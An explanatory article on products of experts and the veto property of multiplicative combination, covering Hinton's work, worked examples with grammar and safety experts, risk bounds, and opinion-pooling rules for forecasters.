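# Products of experts and the veto property of multiplicative combination

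## What does it mean to combine models by multiplying them?

A product of experts combines several probability models into one. For each possible outcome, it multiplies the probabilities that the models assign, then rescales the products so that they sum to one across all outcomes. In machine learning, the component models are called "experts", a term that doesn't imply human expertise. The name comes from *Products of Experts*, a short conference paper that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, then at University College London, presented in 1999.

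Unlike averaging, multiplication lets a single expert almost rule out an outcome that the others favour, because one factor close to zero pulls the whole product close to zero. Researchers have since used multiplication to pool the opinions of forecasters, steer the text that language models produce, and merge several objectives into one reward. This veto is a side effect in some of these uses and intended in others, because a component that detects unsafe outcomes could in principle block them on its own.

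### Two ways to combine distributions

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a number between zero and one, and these numbers sum to one. An outcome can be anything the model describes, such as an image, a sentence, or the next word. Suppose n experts each supply a distribution over the same outcomes, where pᵢ(x) is the probability that expert i assigns to outcome x.

The more familiar combination is the mixture, a weighted arithmetic average:

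p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

The weights are positive and sum to one, so the result is already a probability distribution. Sampling from a mixture means picking one expert at random, with the weights as the probabilities, and drawing the outcome from that expert alone.

The product of experts replaces addition with multiplication:

p(x) = p₁(x) × p₂(x) × … × pₙ(x) / Z

Here Z is the normaliser, the sum of the multiplied values over all possible outcomes. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Z is often hard to compute because the sum includes every outcome, and even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

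Suppose one expert checks only whether the tense of a sentence is right, and another checks only whether subject and verb agree in number. Each spreads 90% of its probability evenly over the sentences that pass its own test.

| Sentence | Tense expert | Number expert | Mixture, equal weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday the dogs were loud | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Yesterday the dogs was loud | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
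| Yesterday the dogs are loud | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Yesterday the dogs is loud | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The multiplied value for the correct sentence is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. The four multiplied values add up to Z = 0.25, so the product gives the correct sentence a probability of 0.2025 / 0.25 = 0.81, even though neither expert can single it out alone. The product gives 18% of its probability to sentences with exactly one mistake, while the mixture gives them 50%.

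Many applications also give the experts unequal influence by raising each probability to a power:

p(x) = p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ / Z

An expert with a weight of zero has no effect, and a larger weight sharpens its distribution. When the weights sum to one, the combination is a geometric mean. With weights of one half each, the two grammar experts give the correct sentence a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.81.

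### Products as sums of logarithms

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the plain product of experts can also take this form:

log p(x) = log p₁(x) + log p₂(x) + … + log pₙ(x) − log Z

A product of models is usually computed by adding log probabilities, which explains much of how it behaves. Hinton's lecture notes *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models* (2013) explain that a mixture adds contributions on the scale of probabilities, while a product adds them on the scale of log probabilities. The logarithm of 0.45 is about −0.8, that of 0.05 about −3.0, and that of 0.000001 about −13.8. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, but no probability can contribute more than log 1 = 0. An expert can therefore count much more strongly against an outcome than for it.

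Language models also work with logarithms of probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A logit is therefore a log probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. If two models have the same vocabulary, adding their logits and applying softmax gives the normalized product of their next-token distributions.

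A reward function assigns each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, and a training algorithm adjusts a model so that its outputs get more reward. Rewards are not probabilities and can be negative, but their exponentials are always positive, so they can be used as experts in a product. Hinton noted in 1999 that an expert need only assign a positive number to each outcome, because normalising turns the product into a probability distribution. Multiplying a model's probability by an exponentiated reward is the same as adding the reward to the log probability.

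The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and grows when Q gives low probability to outcomes that are common under P. If Q gives zero probability to an outcome that P can produce, the divergence is infinite. D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ.

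### Hinton's case for multiplication

Hinton multiplied models to handle data with many dimensions, such as images, and not for safety. He thought mixtures were badly suited to such data. Both the 1999 paper and its longer successor, Hinton (2002), *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, use the human face as an example. About 35 numbers are enough to specify a face's shape, pose, expression and illumination, and people perceive all of them quite precisely under good viewing conditions. For a mixture to cover the whole range of faces with a manageable number of models, each model has to be broad, and averaging broad distributions cannot give a precise one.

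The survey *When Gaussian Process Meets Big Data* (2018) states that a mixture is never sharper than its sharpest expert. This is because an average cannot exceed the largest of the values that go into it. In the table, no mixture of the two experts can give any sentence more than 0.45, whatever the weights. Hinton's lecture notes *Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2013) say that a mixture can never be sharper than the individual distributions. Read literally, that is too strong, since averaging a sharp distribution with a vague one gives something sharper than the vague one.

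Hinton granted that a mixture with enough components can approximate complicated smooth distributions as accurately as one likes. But mixtures are inefficient when every combination of pose, expression and lighting needs its own component, because the number of components becomes enormous.

A product avoids this because each expert can enforce one constraint and ignore everything else. For handwritten digits, Hinton suggested one low-resolution model for the overall shape and several local models to ensure that small patches of the image contain properly formed stroke segments. For sentences, he proposed one expert for tense agreement and another for number agreement between subject and verb. The 2002 paper added a third that favours putting size adjectives before colour adjectives.

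So an expert in a product can be a poor model by itself. A model used alone must waste as little probability as possible on outcomes that never occur. Hinton observed that each expert in a product can waste a great deal, provided that different experts waste it in different places. The tense expert in the table puts 0.45 on "the dogs was loud", and the number expert makes up for it. Hinton's 2000 technical report, an earlier version of the 2002 paper, explained that when the experts differ, the multiplied values have a small total, so dividing by that total to normalise them magnifies the probability of the outcomes on which the experts agree. In the grammar example, the total Z is one quarter, so normalising multiplies every value by four.

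Hinton first tested the idea on a toy problem with points on a plane in 24 tight clusters, arranged as a grid with one position left empty. He fitted a product of 15 experts. Five were unnecessary and stayed vague. The others became long, thin ellipses along one axis or the other, and each cluster lay where two ellipses crossed. A mixture of ordinary bell-shaped distributions would have needed one for each cluster. When Hinton generated new points from the fitted product, some of them landed in the empty position. This happened because the experts had learned the rows and columns, and a product rules out a point only if at least one expert gives it low probability, which none did at that crossing.

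In the 1999 paper, Hinton also trained one product of 100 experts on a thousand real images of handwritten 2s and another on a thousand images of 3s. A simple classifier that compared the two products' scores made two errors on 200 test images.

A product can also be less sharp than its experts. If one expert gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the normalized product gives each outcome 0.5. In his 2013 notes on energy-based models, Hinton writes that combining his experts gives a sharper distribution when their preferred regions are close together, but can give a vaguer one, with several peaks, when the regions are far apart.

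### Drawing until all the experts agree

Hinton described a procedure for sampling from a product of experts. Each expert independently generates an outcome. If all the outcomes are identical, the procedure keeps that outcome; otherwise it discards the whole set and starts again. The outcomes it keeps follow the product distribution exactly, because the probability that all the experts draw x is p₁(x) × p₂(x) × … × pₙ(x), and discarding the failed rounds has the same effect as dividing by Z.

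For the plain product, Z is the probability that the experts all draw the same outcome in a round. The two grammar experts agree in a quarter of rounds, so one accepted sentence takes four attempts on average, and 81% of the accepted sentences are the correct one. If one expert almost never draws an outcome, that outcome will almost never be accepted, however often the others draw it. Hinton recommended the procedure as a way to understand the product rather than as a practical method, because with realistic images the experts would almost never draw the same one.

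The same difficulty with Z also hindered training. Fitting a product to data requires knowing how Z changes as the experts change, which requires samples from the product. Obtaining those samples normally takes a long simulation. Contrastive divergence, the training method named in the title of the 2002 paper, avoided the long simulation by running only one step from each data point and correcting the experts according to how the result differed from that point.

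Hinton's new step was to train the experts together. Statisticians had long combined already formed opinions by averaging their logarithms, as he acknowledged, and he borrowed a result about geometric means from that setting. If P is the true distribution and Q₁ to Qₙ are the experts, the KL divergence from P to their geometric mean equals the weighted average of the experts' own divergences, minus a bonus of −log Z. For a geometric mean, Z is one when all the experts are identical and below one otherwise, so the bonus is never negative, and it grows as the experts disagree more. If the correct sentence in the table is the only one that ever occurs, each grammar expert has a divergence of 0.80. Z is also 0.80, by coincidence, so the bonus is 0.22 and the geometric mean has a divergence of 0.58.

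The comparison is with the average expert, though, so the best expert may still beat the combination. The result also doesn't protect against an expert that is badly wrong. If a single expert assigns zero probability to something that happens, its divergence is infinite, so the average is infinite too and the guarantee puts no limit on the combination's divergence.

### The power to pass and the power to veto

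The 1999 paper already described a veto without using the word. If data satisfy one constraint but violate others, the other experts rule them out by giving them low probability. In *Product of experts*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Scholarpedia, the machine-learning researcher Max Welling (2007) compared the outcome to a bill before a legislature. A single expert can pass the bill in a mixture, but can veto it in a product.

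Both halves of the comparison are approximate. An expert in a mixture can pass an outcome only to the extent of its weight. If one of ten equally weighted experts gives an outcome probability 1, the mixture gives it at least 0.1. In a product, a low probability counts as a veto only relative to what the experts assign to the alternatives, because Z rescales all the probabilities. Welling describes each expert in a mixture as a soft template, where an outcome is likely if it roughly matches any one of them, and each expert in a product as a soft constraint, where a likely outcome has to satisfy all of them at least approximately. *Products of Weighted Logic Programs* (2010), a paper on combining reasoning algorithms, describes the winning outcome as the one "least objectionable to all experts".

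Hinton later used the word "veto" himself, writing in his 2013 notes that any expert in a product can veto any point by giving it a density of zero. He warned that a product should not contain overconfident experts, but he thought the danger manageable because vague experts, which rarely assign densities near zero, can still have a sharp product.

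## Why can one expert rule out an outcome?

Because no probability is larger than one, a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, however high the others are. In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) used this inequality in a study of ways to merge the outputs of several classifiers (models that sort inputs into classes). They called multiplication a "severe rule" because it lets any one classifier veto an outcome. Dividing by Z to rescale the products doesn't undo the veto, because it changes every outcome's value by the same factor, so an outcome with a lower product than the others still has a lower probability.

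### Three outcomes and two experts

Suppose a base model, a general language model whose output other experts modify, assigns probabilities to three replies, A, B and C. It gives the highest probability to A, which is unsafe. A second expert, which detects unsafe replies, gives A a probability of 1 in 10,000 and splits the rest almost evenly between B and C.

| Reply | Base model | Safety expert | Equal mixture | Plain product | Geometric mean, equal weights |
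|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (unsafe) | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 30.0% | 0.03% | 1.25% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 40.0% | 74.98% | 62.61% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.4999 | 30.0% | 24.99% | 36.14% |

The mixture gives A the average of 0.60 and 0.0001, which is about 0.30. If the safety expert had given A exactly zero, the result would be almost the same. Because the safety expert has half the weight, it can at most halve the base model's probability for A.

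The plain product multiplies the two columns, which gives 0.00006 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.04999 for C. Dividing by their sum, Z = 0.20005, gives A a probability of about 0.03%. The geometric mean takes the square root of each product before rescaling. The roots are about 0.0077, 0.387 and 0.224, which sum to Z = 0.619, so A gets 1.25%. One expert's low value for A therefore cuts A's probability by a factor of 2,000 in the plain product and by a factor of 48 in the geometric mean.

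### The odds formula

Comparing two outcomes x and y is easier than computing their probabilities, because Z cancels:

p(x) / p(y) = (p₁(x) / p₁(y))^w₁ × (p₂(x) / p₂(y))^w₂ × … × (pₙ(x) / pₙ(y))^wₙ

The combined ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes is the product of the experts' ratios, each raised to that expert's weight. In the example, the base model makes A twice as likely as B, and the safety expert makes B 5,000 times as likely as A. The plain product therefore makes B 2,500 times as likely as A. With weights of one half, the geometric mean makes B 50 times as likely as A, since 50 is the square root of 2,500.

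An expert's influence on the choice between two outcomes depends on the ratio of the probabilities it gives them. If it gives both the same probability, the ratio is one and the expert has no influence on the choice, even if both probabilities are tiny. For example, an expert with no preference among 50,000 tokens gives each a probability of 0.00002 and vetoes none of them.

*Handwritten Digit Recognition by Combined Classifiers* (van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment that fits this account. It combined four classifiers, each using a different numerical description of the same digits. Two of the descriptions stay the same when a digit is rotated, so the classifiers that used them could not tell a 6 from a 9. On their own, those two misclassified about 20% and 15% of the test digits, while the other two each misclassified about 5%. Multiplying the four classifiers'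 probabilities reduced the error to about 1.9%, compared with 3.1% for averaging them. A classifier that cannot separate 6 from 9 should give the two classes similar probabilities, so it has little effect on that choice in a product but still helps with the remaining digits.

Because the logarithm is steeper near zero, the same increase in one expert's probability raises the product by a larger factor when that probability is low than when it is high. Raising the probability from 0.0001 to 0.0101 makes the product 101 times as large, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the product by only about 1%.

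### Exact zeros and near-zeros

A hard veto occurs when one expert assigns an outcome a value of exactly zero. The outcome's combined value is then zero, whatever finite values the other experts assign. The vetoing expert's weight doesn't matter as long as it is positive, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) call this the "veto effect" in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a theory of neural networks as groups of smaller agents. The combination rule fails if every outcome gets a zero from at least one expert, because all the combined values and Z are then zero, and the values can't be rescaled into a distribution.

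A soft veto, by contrast, gives an outcome a small but nonzero probability, so other experts can outweigh it. Suppose one expert makes an outcome 10,000 times less likely than its rival, and four others each make it 10 times more likely. The five ratios multiply to exactly one, so the combined model favors neither outcome. A fifth expert like those four would make the outcome 10 times more likely than its rival. This can happen even if each supporting expert favors the outcome only mildly and has no information about the reason for the veto.

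Whether a veto is hard or soft depends on how the expert produces its probabilities. Softmax never produces an exact zero, except through rounding, so a language model's vetoes are soft. Lee and colleagues also assume strictly positive probabilities in their main theorems, so the absolute veto they describe never occurs there. Developers can create exact zeros by masking, which removes forbidden tokens at each step. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes masking as the most common way to make a model's output obey a grammar or a fixed format.

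An exact zero can also result from a small sample. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier typically estimates the probability of a class from its share of the k most similar training examples. If none of five neighbours belongs to a class, the estimate is zero, although five examples cannot show that the class is impossible. *Improving Product by Moderating k-NN Classifiers* (2001) found that the veto from such zeros made combinations of classifiers perform below their best. The remedy was to adjust the estimates with a Bayesian prior, an assumption about the classes made before seeing the neighbours. With ten classes, for instance, adding one imaginary example of each to the five neighbours would raise the missing class's estimate from zero to 1/15. This puts a floor under the values an expert may assign, so its veto becomes soft instead of hard.

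### How weights dilute a veto

In a geometric mean the weights sum to one, so each expert's ratio is raised to a power below one, which moves it closer to one. A ratio of 1 to 10,000 becomes 1 to 100 when the expert has half of the weight, and 1 to 10 when it has a quarter. With ten equally weighted experts, the same ratio reduces the outcome's relative probability only to about 40% of what it would otherwise be, and with a hundred, to about 91%. At a weight of 1/10, an expert would need a ratio of 1 to 10⁴⁰ to have the same effect as an unweighted ratio of 1 to 10,000.

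*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022), which studies how to learn weights for combining forecasters, gives a small example of the same effect. One forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 50%. The equal-weight geometric mean is about 3%, and the ordinary average is about 25%. The plain product would leave the event at 0.1%, because a 50% forecast multiplies the odds by one. The paper also shows that if the first forecaster has weight w and gives a probability of e^−T, where T is large, the weighted geometric mean is roughly e^−wT.

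Giving all the experts the same smaller weight never changes which of two outcomes ranks higher. The four supporters and one objector above, for example, still tie at weights of 1/5. But the smaller weight narrows the gap between unequal outcomes, which matters when a system samples. In the first example, a system that always picks the most probable reply would choose B under either multiplicative rule, while one that samples would produce A about 40 times as often under the geometric mean as under the plain product.

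The number of experts can also change the result without adding any information, because multiplying identical experts adds their exponents. Lee and colleagues point out that splitting an expert into identical copies and dividing its weight among them makes no difference. Hinton described the reverse case, in which an expert with a weight of 100 acts like 100 copies of itself. In a plain product, a second copy of the safety expert would strengthen its preference for B over A from 5,000 to 1 to 25 million to 1. In a geometric mean that weights every expert equally, extra copies of the base model weaken the safety expert's influence. Adding eight copies to the first example would give the safety expert a weight of 1/10 and raise A's probability from 1.25% to about 37%.

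Weights need not be fixed in advance. In *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion*, Cao and Fleet (2014) gave each expert an exponent that changes with the input, and the exponents need not sum to a fixed total. An expert's veto power grows without limit as its exponent does. They set the exponent according to how much the training data had reduced the expert's uncertainty at that input, so an expert whose training data told it nothing relevant had no effect on the combined prediction.

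### Averaging evidence or adding it

The two multiplicative rules also treat evidence differently. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats the logarithm of the odds as a unit of evidence. If several forecasters start from the same prior and each learns something different, each one's final log odds are the prior log odds plus the strength of the new evidence. The geometric mean averages these log odds, giving the opinion of an imaginary forecaster with evidence of average strength. This averaging weakens a strong objection when most of the other forecasters have learned nothing. The alternative is to add up all the evidence.

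The plain product adds up the experts' evidence, but it also counts their shared prior once for every expert. Suppose two forecasters start with a probability of 1% for an event and learn nothing new. Each reports 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The geometric mean stays at 1%, while the plain product gives odds of 1 to 9,801, or about 0.01%. This looks like a veto, although neither forecaster has found evidence against the event. Kittler and colleagues derived a product rule that corrects for this by dividing by the prior once for each classifier after the first. Their derivation assumes that the classifiers' measurements are independent within each class, which they conceded may be unrealistic in many situations.

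### The veto as an infinite cost

The geometric mean is also the solution to an optimisation problem, and this gives a second explanation of the veto. Suppose we look for the distribution q that lies as close as possible to all the experts, where the cost of q is the weighted sum of its KL divergences to them:

cost(q) = w₁ × D(q‖p₁) + w₂ × D(q‖p₂) + … + wₙ × D(q‖pₙ)

Each divergence D(q‖pᵢ) is the sum over outcomes of q(x) × log q(x), minus the sum of q(x) × log pᵢ(x). The weights add up to one, so the first part appears once in the total. The second parts combine into the sum of q(x) times the logarithm of p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ. That multiplied value equals Z × P(x), where P is the geometric mean. Substituting gives the result that Lee and colleagues prove:

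cost(q) = D(q‖P) − log Z

The first term is smallest when q equals P, where it is zero, and the second doesn't depend on q. So the geometric mean P gives the lowest possible total, −log Z, which is 0.48 in the three-reply example. The total for the equal mixture is 1.20, mostly because the mixture gives a probability of 30% to a reply that has almost zero probability under the safety expert.

The divergence is infinite if q gives any probability to an outcome to which an expert gives zero, so the distribution that minimizes the total divergence must also give that outcome zero. If the expert's probability is only close to zero, the outcome is penalized heavily but not infinitely, and the best compromise gives it a small probability.

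The mixture minimises the weighted sum of the reverse divergences D(pᵢ‖q), which run from each expert to the result. D(pᵢ‖q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that pᵢ allows, so the mixture has to keep every outcome that at least one expert allows. Chan and colleagues show that both rules belong to a wider family of means, some of which share the product's hard veto.

### A bound on risk

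A safety expert usually has to guard against many unsafe outputs at once. Let rᵢ be the risk of expert i, meaning the total probability that it gives to unsafe outputs. The risk of a mixture is simply the weighted average of the experts' risks. For a geometric mean the corresponding result is an upper limit:

risk ≤ r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × … × rₙ^wₙ / Z

This follows from Hölder's inequality. For non-negative numbers aᵢ(x) and weights that sum to one, the inequality states that

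the sum over x of a₁(x)^w₁ × … × aₙ(x)^wₙ ≤ (the sum of a₁(x))^w₁ × … × (the sum of aₙ(x))^wₙ

If aᵢ(x) is the probability that expert i gives output x, and the sums run over only the unsafe outputs, the left side is the combination's unsafe total before rescaling, and each sum on the right is one expert's risk. Dividing both sides by Z gives the bound. If the sums run over all outputs instead, the left side is Z and every sum on the right equals one, so the Z of a geometric mean never exceeds one.

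With a Z close to one, the bound is encouraging. Take a base model with a risk of 10% and a safety expert with a risk of 0.01%, at equal weights. The top of the fraction is the square root of 0.1 × 0.0001, about 0.0032. The limit on the combined risk then depends on how far the experts agree:

| Z | Upper limit on risk |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 0.63% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 32% |
| 0.003 or less | no limit below 100% |

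The actual risk can be as high as the weak limits at the bottom, so their weakness isn't just a flaw in the proof. The following example has one unsafe reply and two safe ones. Both versions of the safety expert give the unsafe reply a probability of 0.0001, but they differ about which safe reply is likely.

| | Base model | Safety expert that agrees on the safe replies | Safety expert that disagrees |
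|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reply | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| First safe reply | 0.899999 | 0.999899 | 0.000001 |
| Second safe reply | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.999899 |
| Z of the geometric mean | | 0.95 | 0.0051 |
| Risk of the geometric mean | | 0.33% | 62% |

In the last column, each expert nearly vetoes the safe reply the other favors, giving it a lower probability than the safety expert gives the unsafe reply. The unsafe reply therefore becomes the most likely, and the combination has a risk of 62%, although neither expert has a risk above 10%. The plain product has an even higher risk, 84%. Its risk has a similar limit, the product of the experts' risks divided by its own Z, but that Z is even smaller.

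This cannot happen with only two outcomes. Lee and colleagues show that the geometric mean of two experts then always lies between their probabilities. If both experts in the last column had reported only whether a reply was safe or unsafe, the combined risk would have been 0.33%. The danger comes from multiplying detailed distributions that differ in ways unrelated to safety.

A product can also do better than both of its experts. Chan and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B two different prompts for sorting words alphabetically. The prompts led to correct answers with probabilities of 37.1% and 35.9%. Mixing the two distributions gave 37.5%, and multiplying them gave 41.2%. In exact arithmetic, a mixture cannot be more accurate than its better expert, because its accuracy is an average of theirs. The mixture's 37.5% is slightly above that limit because of sampling. Whether a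 product beats its experts depends on where they agree.

### Forcing an outcome by vetoing the rest

An expert in a product can block an outcome, and it can also force one by giving every alternative a probability near zero. This follows from the odds formula, in which the result depends only on ratios.

The base model from the first example gives C only 0.10. If we add an expert that gives A and B 0.0001 each and C 0.9998, the plain product gives C 99.9%, the equal-weight geometric mean gives it 96%, and the mixture gives it 55%. In this case, multiplication gives a single expert more power to push an outcome through than averaging does, which matters if the expert is mistaken or hostile. However, an exact zero for C from the base model would still block it, and the lower the base model's probability for C, the more extreme the added expert's ratios have to be.

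When experts predict numbers, one can force the outcome through overconfidence alone. *Variational Mixture-of-Experts Autoencoders for Multi-Modal Deep Generative Models* (2019), a paper on models that learn from several kinds of data at once, notes that each expert in a product "holds the power of veto", and that more precise experts have more influence when the experts are bell curves. The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, centred on an average of the two centres, each weighted by one over its variance. If one expert predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the other predicts 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weights are 1 and 100, and the product is centred on 9.9. The first expert gives values near 9.9 a very low probability, but the second gives values near 0 a far lower one, so the product stays close to the second expert's prediction.

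Several experts can also jointly give an outcome a high probability when none of them does so alone. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden, one forecaster gives three outcomes 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and another gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The normalized geometric mean gives the third outcome 94.6%. Neyman and Roughgarden consider this sensible if the forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a probability of 10% happen 10% of the time. Each forecaster has then found strong evidence against a different outcome, which leaves the third as the only likely one.

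The same elimination can produce a strange result when experts assign exact zeros. Suppose one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.99, 0.01 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.01 and 0.99. Only the middle outcome has a nonzero probability from both, so any product of the two gives it 100%, although each expert gave it only 1%. This is correct if both zeros are correct, but if either is a mistake and the middle outcome is unsafe, combining the experts has raised the risk from 1% to 100%.

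## Should one expert's near-zero settle the matter?

Statisticians and philosophers have argued since at least the 1960s about whether one low probability should have as much effect as multiplication gives it. They call the subject opinion pooling, and they have mostly had human forecasters in mind. A pooling rule combines several people's probability distributions into a single distribution for the group.

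### Linear and logarithmic pools

A linear pool is the mixture, a logarithmic pool is the geometric mean, and multiplicative pooling is the plain product, sometimes with one extra factor. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) and *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compare these rules by their axioms, which are properties a good rule might have.

| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Plain product |
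|---|---|---|---|
| A zero from every expert stays zero | yes | yes | yes |
| A zero from one expert binds the group | no | yes | yes |
| Identical distributions stay unchanged | yes | yes | no |
| A probability on which all agree stays unchanged | yes | no | no |
| Updating on shared evidence can come before or after pooling | no | yes | only if the evidence simply excludes outcomes |
| Merging outcomes doesn't change the result | yes | no | no |

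Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, list among the logarithmic pool's known limitations that one expert's zero forces the pooled probability to zero. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, discuss an interpretation that makes sense of this property. If people assign zero only to what their evidence rules out, a group that adopts every member's zeros has pooled its evidence.

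With at least three outcomes, mixtures are the only rules that return the experts' distribution when they all agree and make the group's probability for an event depend only on the probabilities the experts give that event. A rule with a binding veto must therefore lack at least one of these properties. The geometric mean lacks the second, so the group's probability for an event can also depend on the probabilities the experts give other outcomes.

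### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose all the experts learn the same new fact. The group can update each expert's distribution and then pool them, or pool first and update the result. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same distribution.

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each outcome x by a likelihood L(x), the probability of the new fact if x is true, and then rescales. If all the experts update on the same fact before their distributions are combined, the likelihoods in a geometric mean combine as L(x)^w₁ × … × L(x)^wₙ. The weights sum to one, so this equals L(x), and updating before or after combining gives the same result. In a plain product of n experts, the likelihoods combine as L(x)ⁿ, so the shared fact counts n times. The exception is a fact that only rules out some outcomes, because its likelihoods are all zero or one, and raising those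 to a power doesn't change them.

Russell and colleagues show how a group that averages its members' probabilities can accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Half of a company's board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, while the other half gives the reverse. Everyone considers the two ventures independent. A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of that at 5/9, so the board accepts. Once the anvil factory has succeeded or failed, the broker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the first bet loses. The members' average probability for that is 1/2, so the board accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and is certain to receive only $37,000.

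The geometric mean would have given each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4. The board would then have put the first bet's chance at 1/2 and refused it, which avoids the loss but overrules a judgement that every member shares. Russell and colleagues prove that, for a group of two, no rule can treat both members alike, keep every probability on which they agree, and give the same result whether updating comes before or after combining.

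Elkin and Pettigrew question whether external Bayesianity is desirable. In their example, Daniel thinks a certain horse very likely won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. Both then learn that the horse won. Daniel's record is now better, so his opinion should arguably count for more, but external Bayesianity keeps the weights fixed. If the group instead mixes the opinions first and then updates, the result is a mixture of the updated opinions, with each person's weight adjusted in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened. Had the board adjusted its weights this way, averaging would have given the second bet a chance of 4/9, too low to accept.

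With fixed weights, an expert who assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an event that then happened keeps as much veto power as before.

### How the outcomes are divided up

The geometric mean can also change when someone merges or splits outcomes. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give "no rain" a probability of 50%. One thinks heavy rain half as likely as light rain, and the other thinks it twice as likely. Pooling over "rain" and "no rain" leaves the chance of no rain at 50%, but pooling over heavy rain, light rain and no rain raises it to 51.5%.

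The difference can be much larger when one expert gives a near-zero probability. In every row below, the first expert gives an event 10%, the second gives it 0.1%, and both have equal weight. The rows differ only in their level of detail.

| Outcomes | First expert | Second expert | Event under the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event / no event | 10% / 90% | 0.1% / 99.9% | 1.04% |
| Event / two kinds of non-event | 10% / 89%, 1% | 0.1% / 0.9%, 99% | 5.0% |
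| Two kinds of event / no event | 9.9%, 0.1% / 90% | 0.001%, 0.099% / 99.9% | 0.21% |

The mixture gives 5.05% in each case, but the geometric mean varies. By Hölder's inequality, splitting an outcome lowers its total value before rescaling if the experts disagree about the proportions of the parts, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. When they disagree, splitting the event strengthens the veto against it, while splitting the alternatives weakens the veto.

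Mennen (2021), in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, considers it a decisive fault that the geometric mean's answer to one question can depend on which other questions someone asks. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the other two. If we ask only about A, the geometric mean gives it 32.5%. The same holds for B and for C, so the three probabilities add up to about 97%. If we ask about all three together, each gets one third.

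Sevilla (2021), in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, instead attributes the discrepancy to merging B and C into "not A". When evidence bears differently on B and C, its effect on "not A" is an average of the two effects, weighted by how likely B and C were beforehand. Two people with different priors will therefore summarise the same evidence about "not A" differently, and reporting only on A loses information. Sevilla concedes that this explanation leaves open which level of detail is the right one.

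Dietrich and List warn that under the geometric mean, the person who draws up the list of events has some influence over the result. Adding hail to the list, for example, can change the group's probability of snow, which cannot happen under a mixture. They also doubt that it is always good to ignore other events, as a mixture does. It seems odd, for instance, that the group's probability for "snow or wind" should ignore what the experts think about snow and wind separately.

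### The case for letting a near-zero count

Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider with private information gives it 0.1%. The average is 5.05%. If the insider had said 0.01%, the average would be 5.005%, so a tenfold change in the better-informed estimate barely affects the result. The normalized geometric mean is 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, p / (1 − p).

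This example makes the case easier because we know that the person with the extreme estimate is better informed. A reader who replied to Mennen gave a reason to expect this more generally, using a simulation in which experts watch the same evidence unfold but stop at random times. Those who watch longer tend to reach more extreme probabilities, so an extreme estimate is a sign of information even if nobody knows who watched longest. Across a wide range of settings, averaging the logarithms of the odds did better than averaging the probabilities.

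There is also a theoretical argument for the geometric mean. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that if the experts started from a common prior, the geometric mean can match a full Bayesian analysis of their opinions. Under standard assumptions, a mixture can do so only in trivial cases.

Forecasting data also favour the geometric mean. In 2014 Satopää, Baron and colleagues compared pooling rules on the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. They scored the rules with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The geometric mean of the odds beat both the average and the median. It did even better when they raised the pooled odds to a power to make them more extreme.

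A later comparison covered 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a median of 78 forecasters per question. The average forecast had a Brier score of 0.138, the median forecast 0.134 and the geometric mean of the odds 0.130. Giving recent forecasts more weight made a bigger difference than the choice of rule, improving the average's score to 0.122 and the geometric mean's to 0.116.

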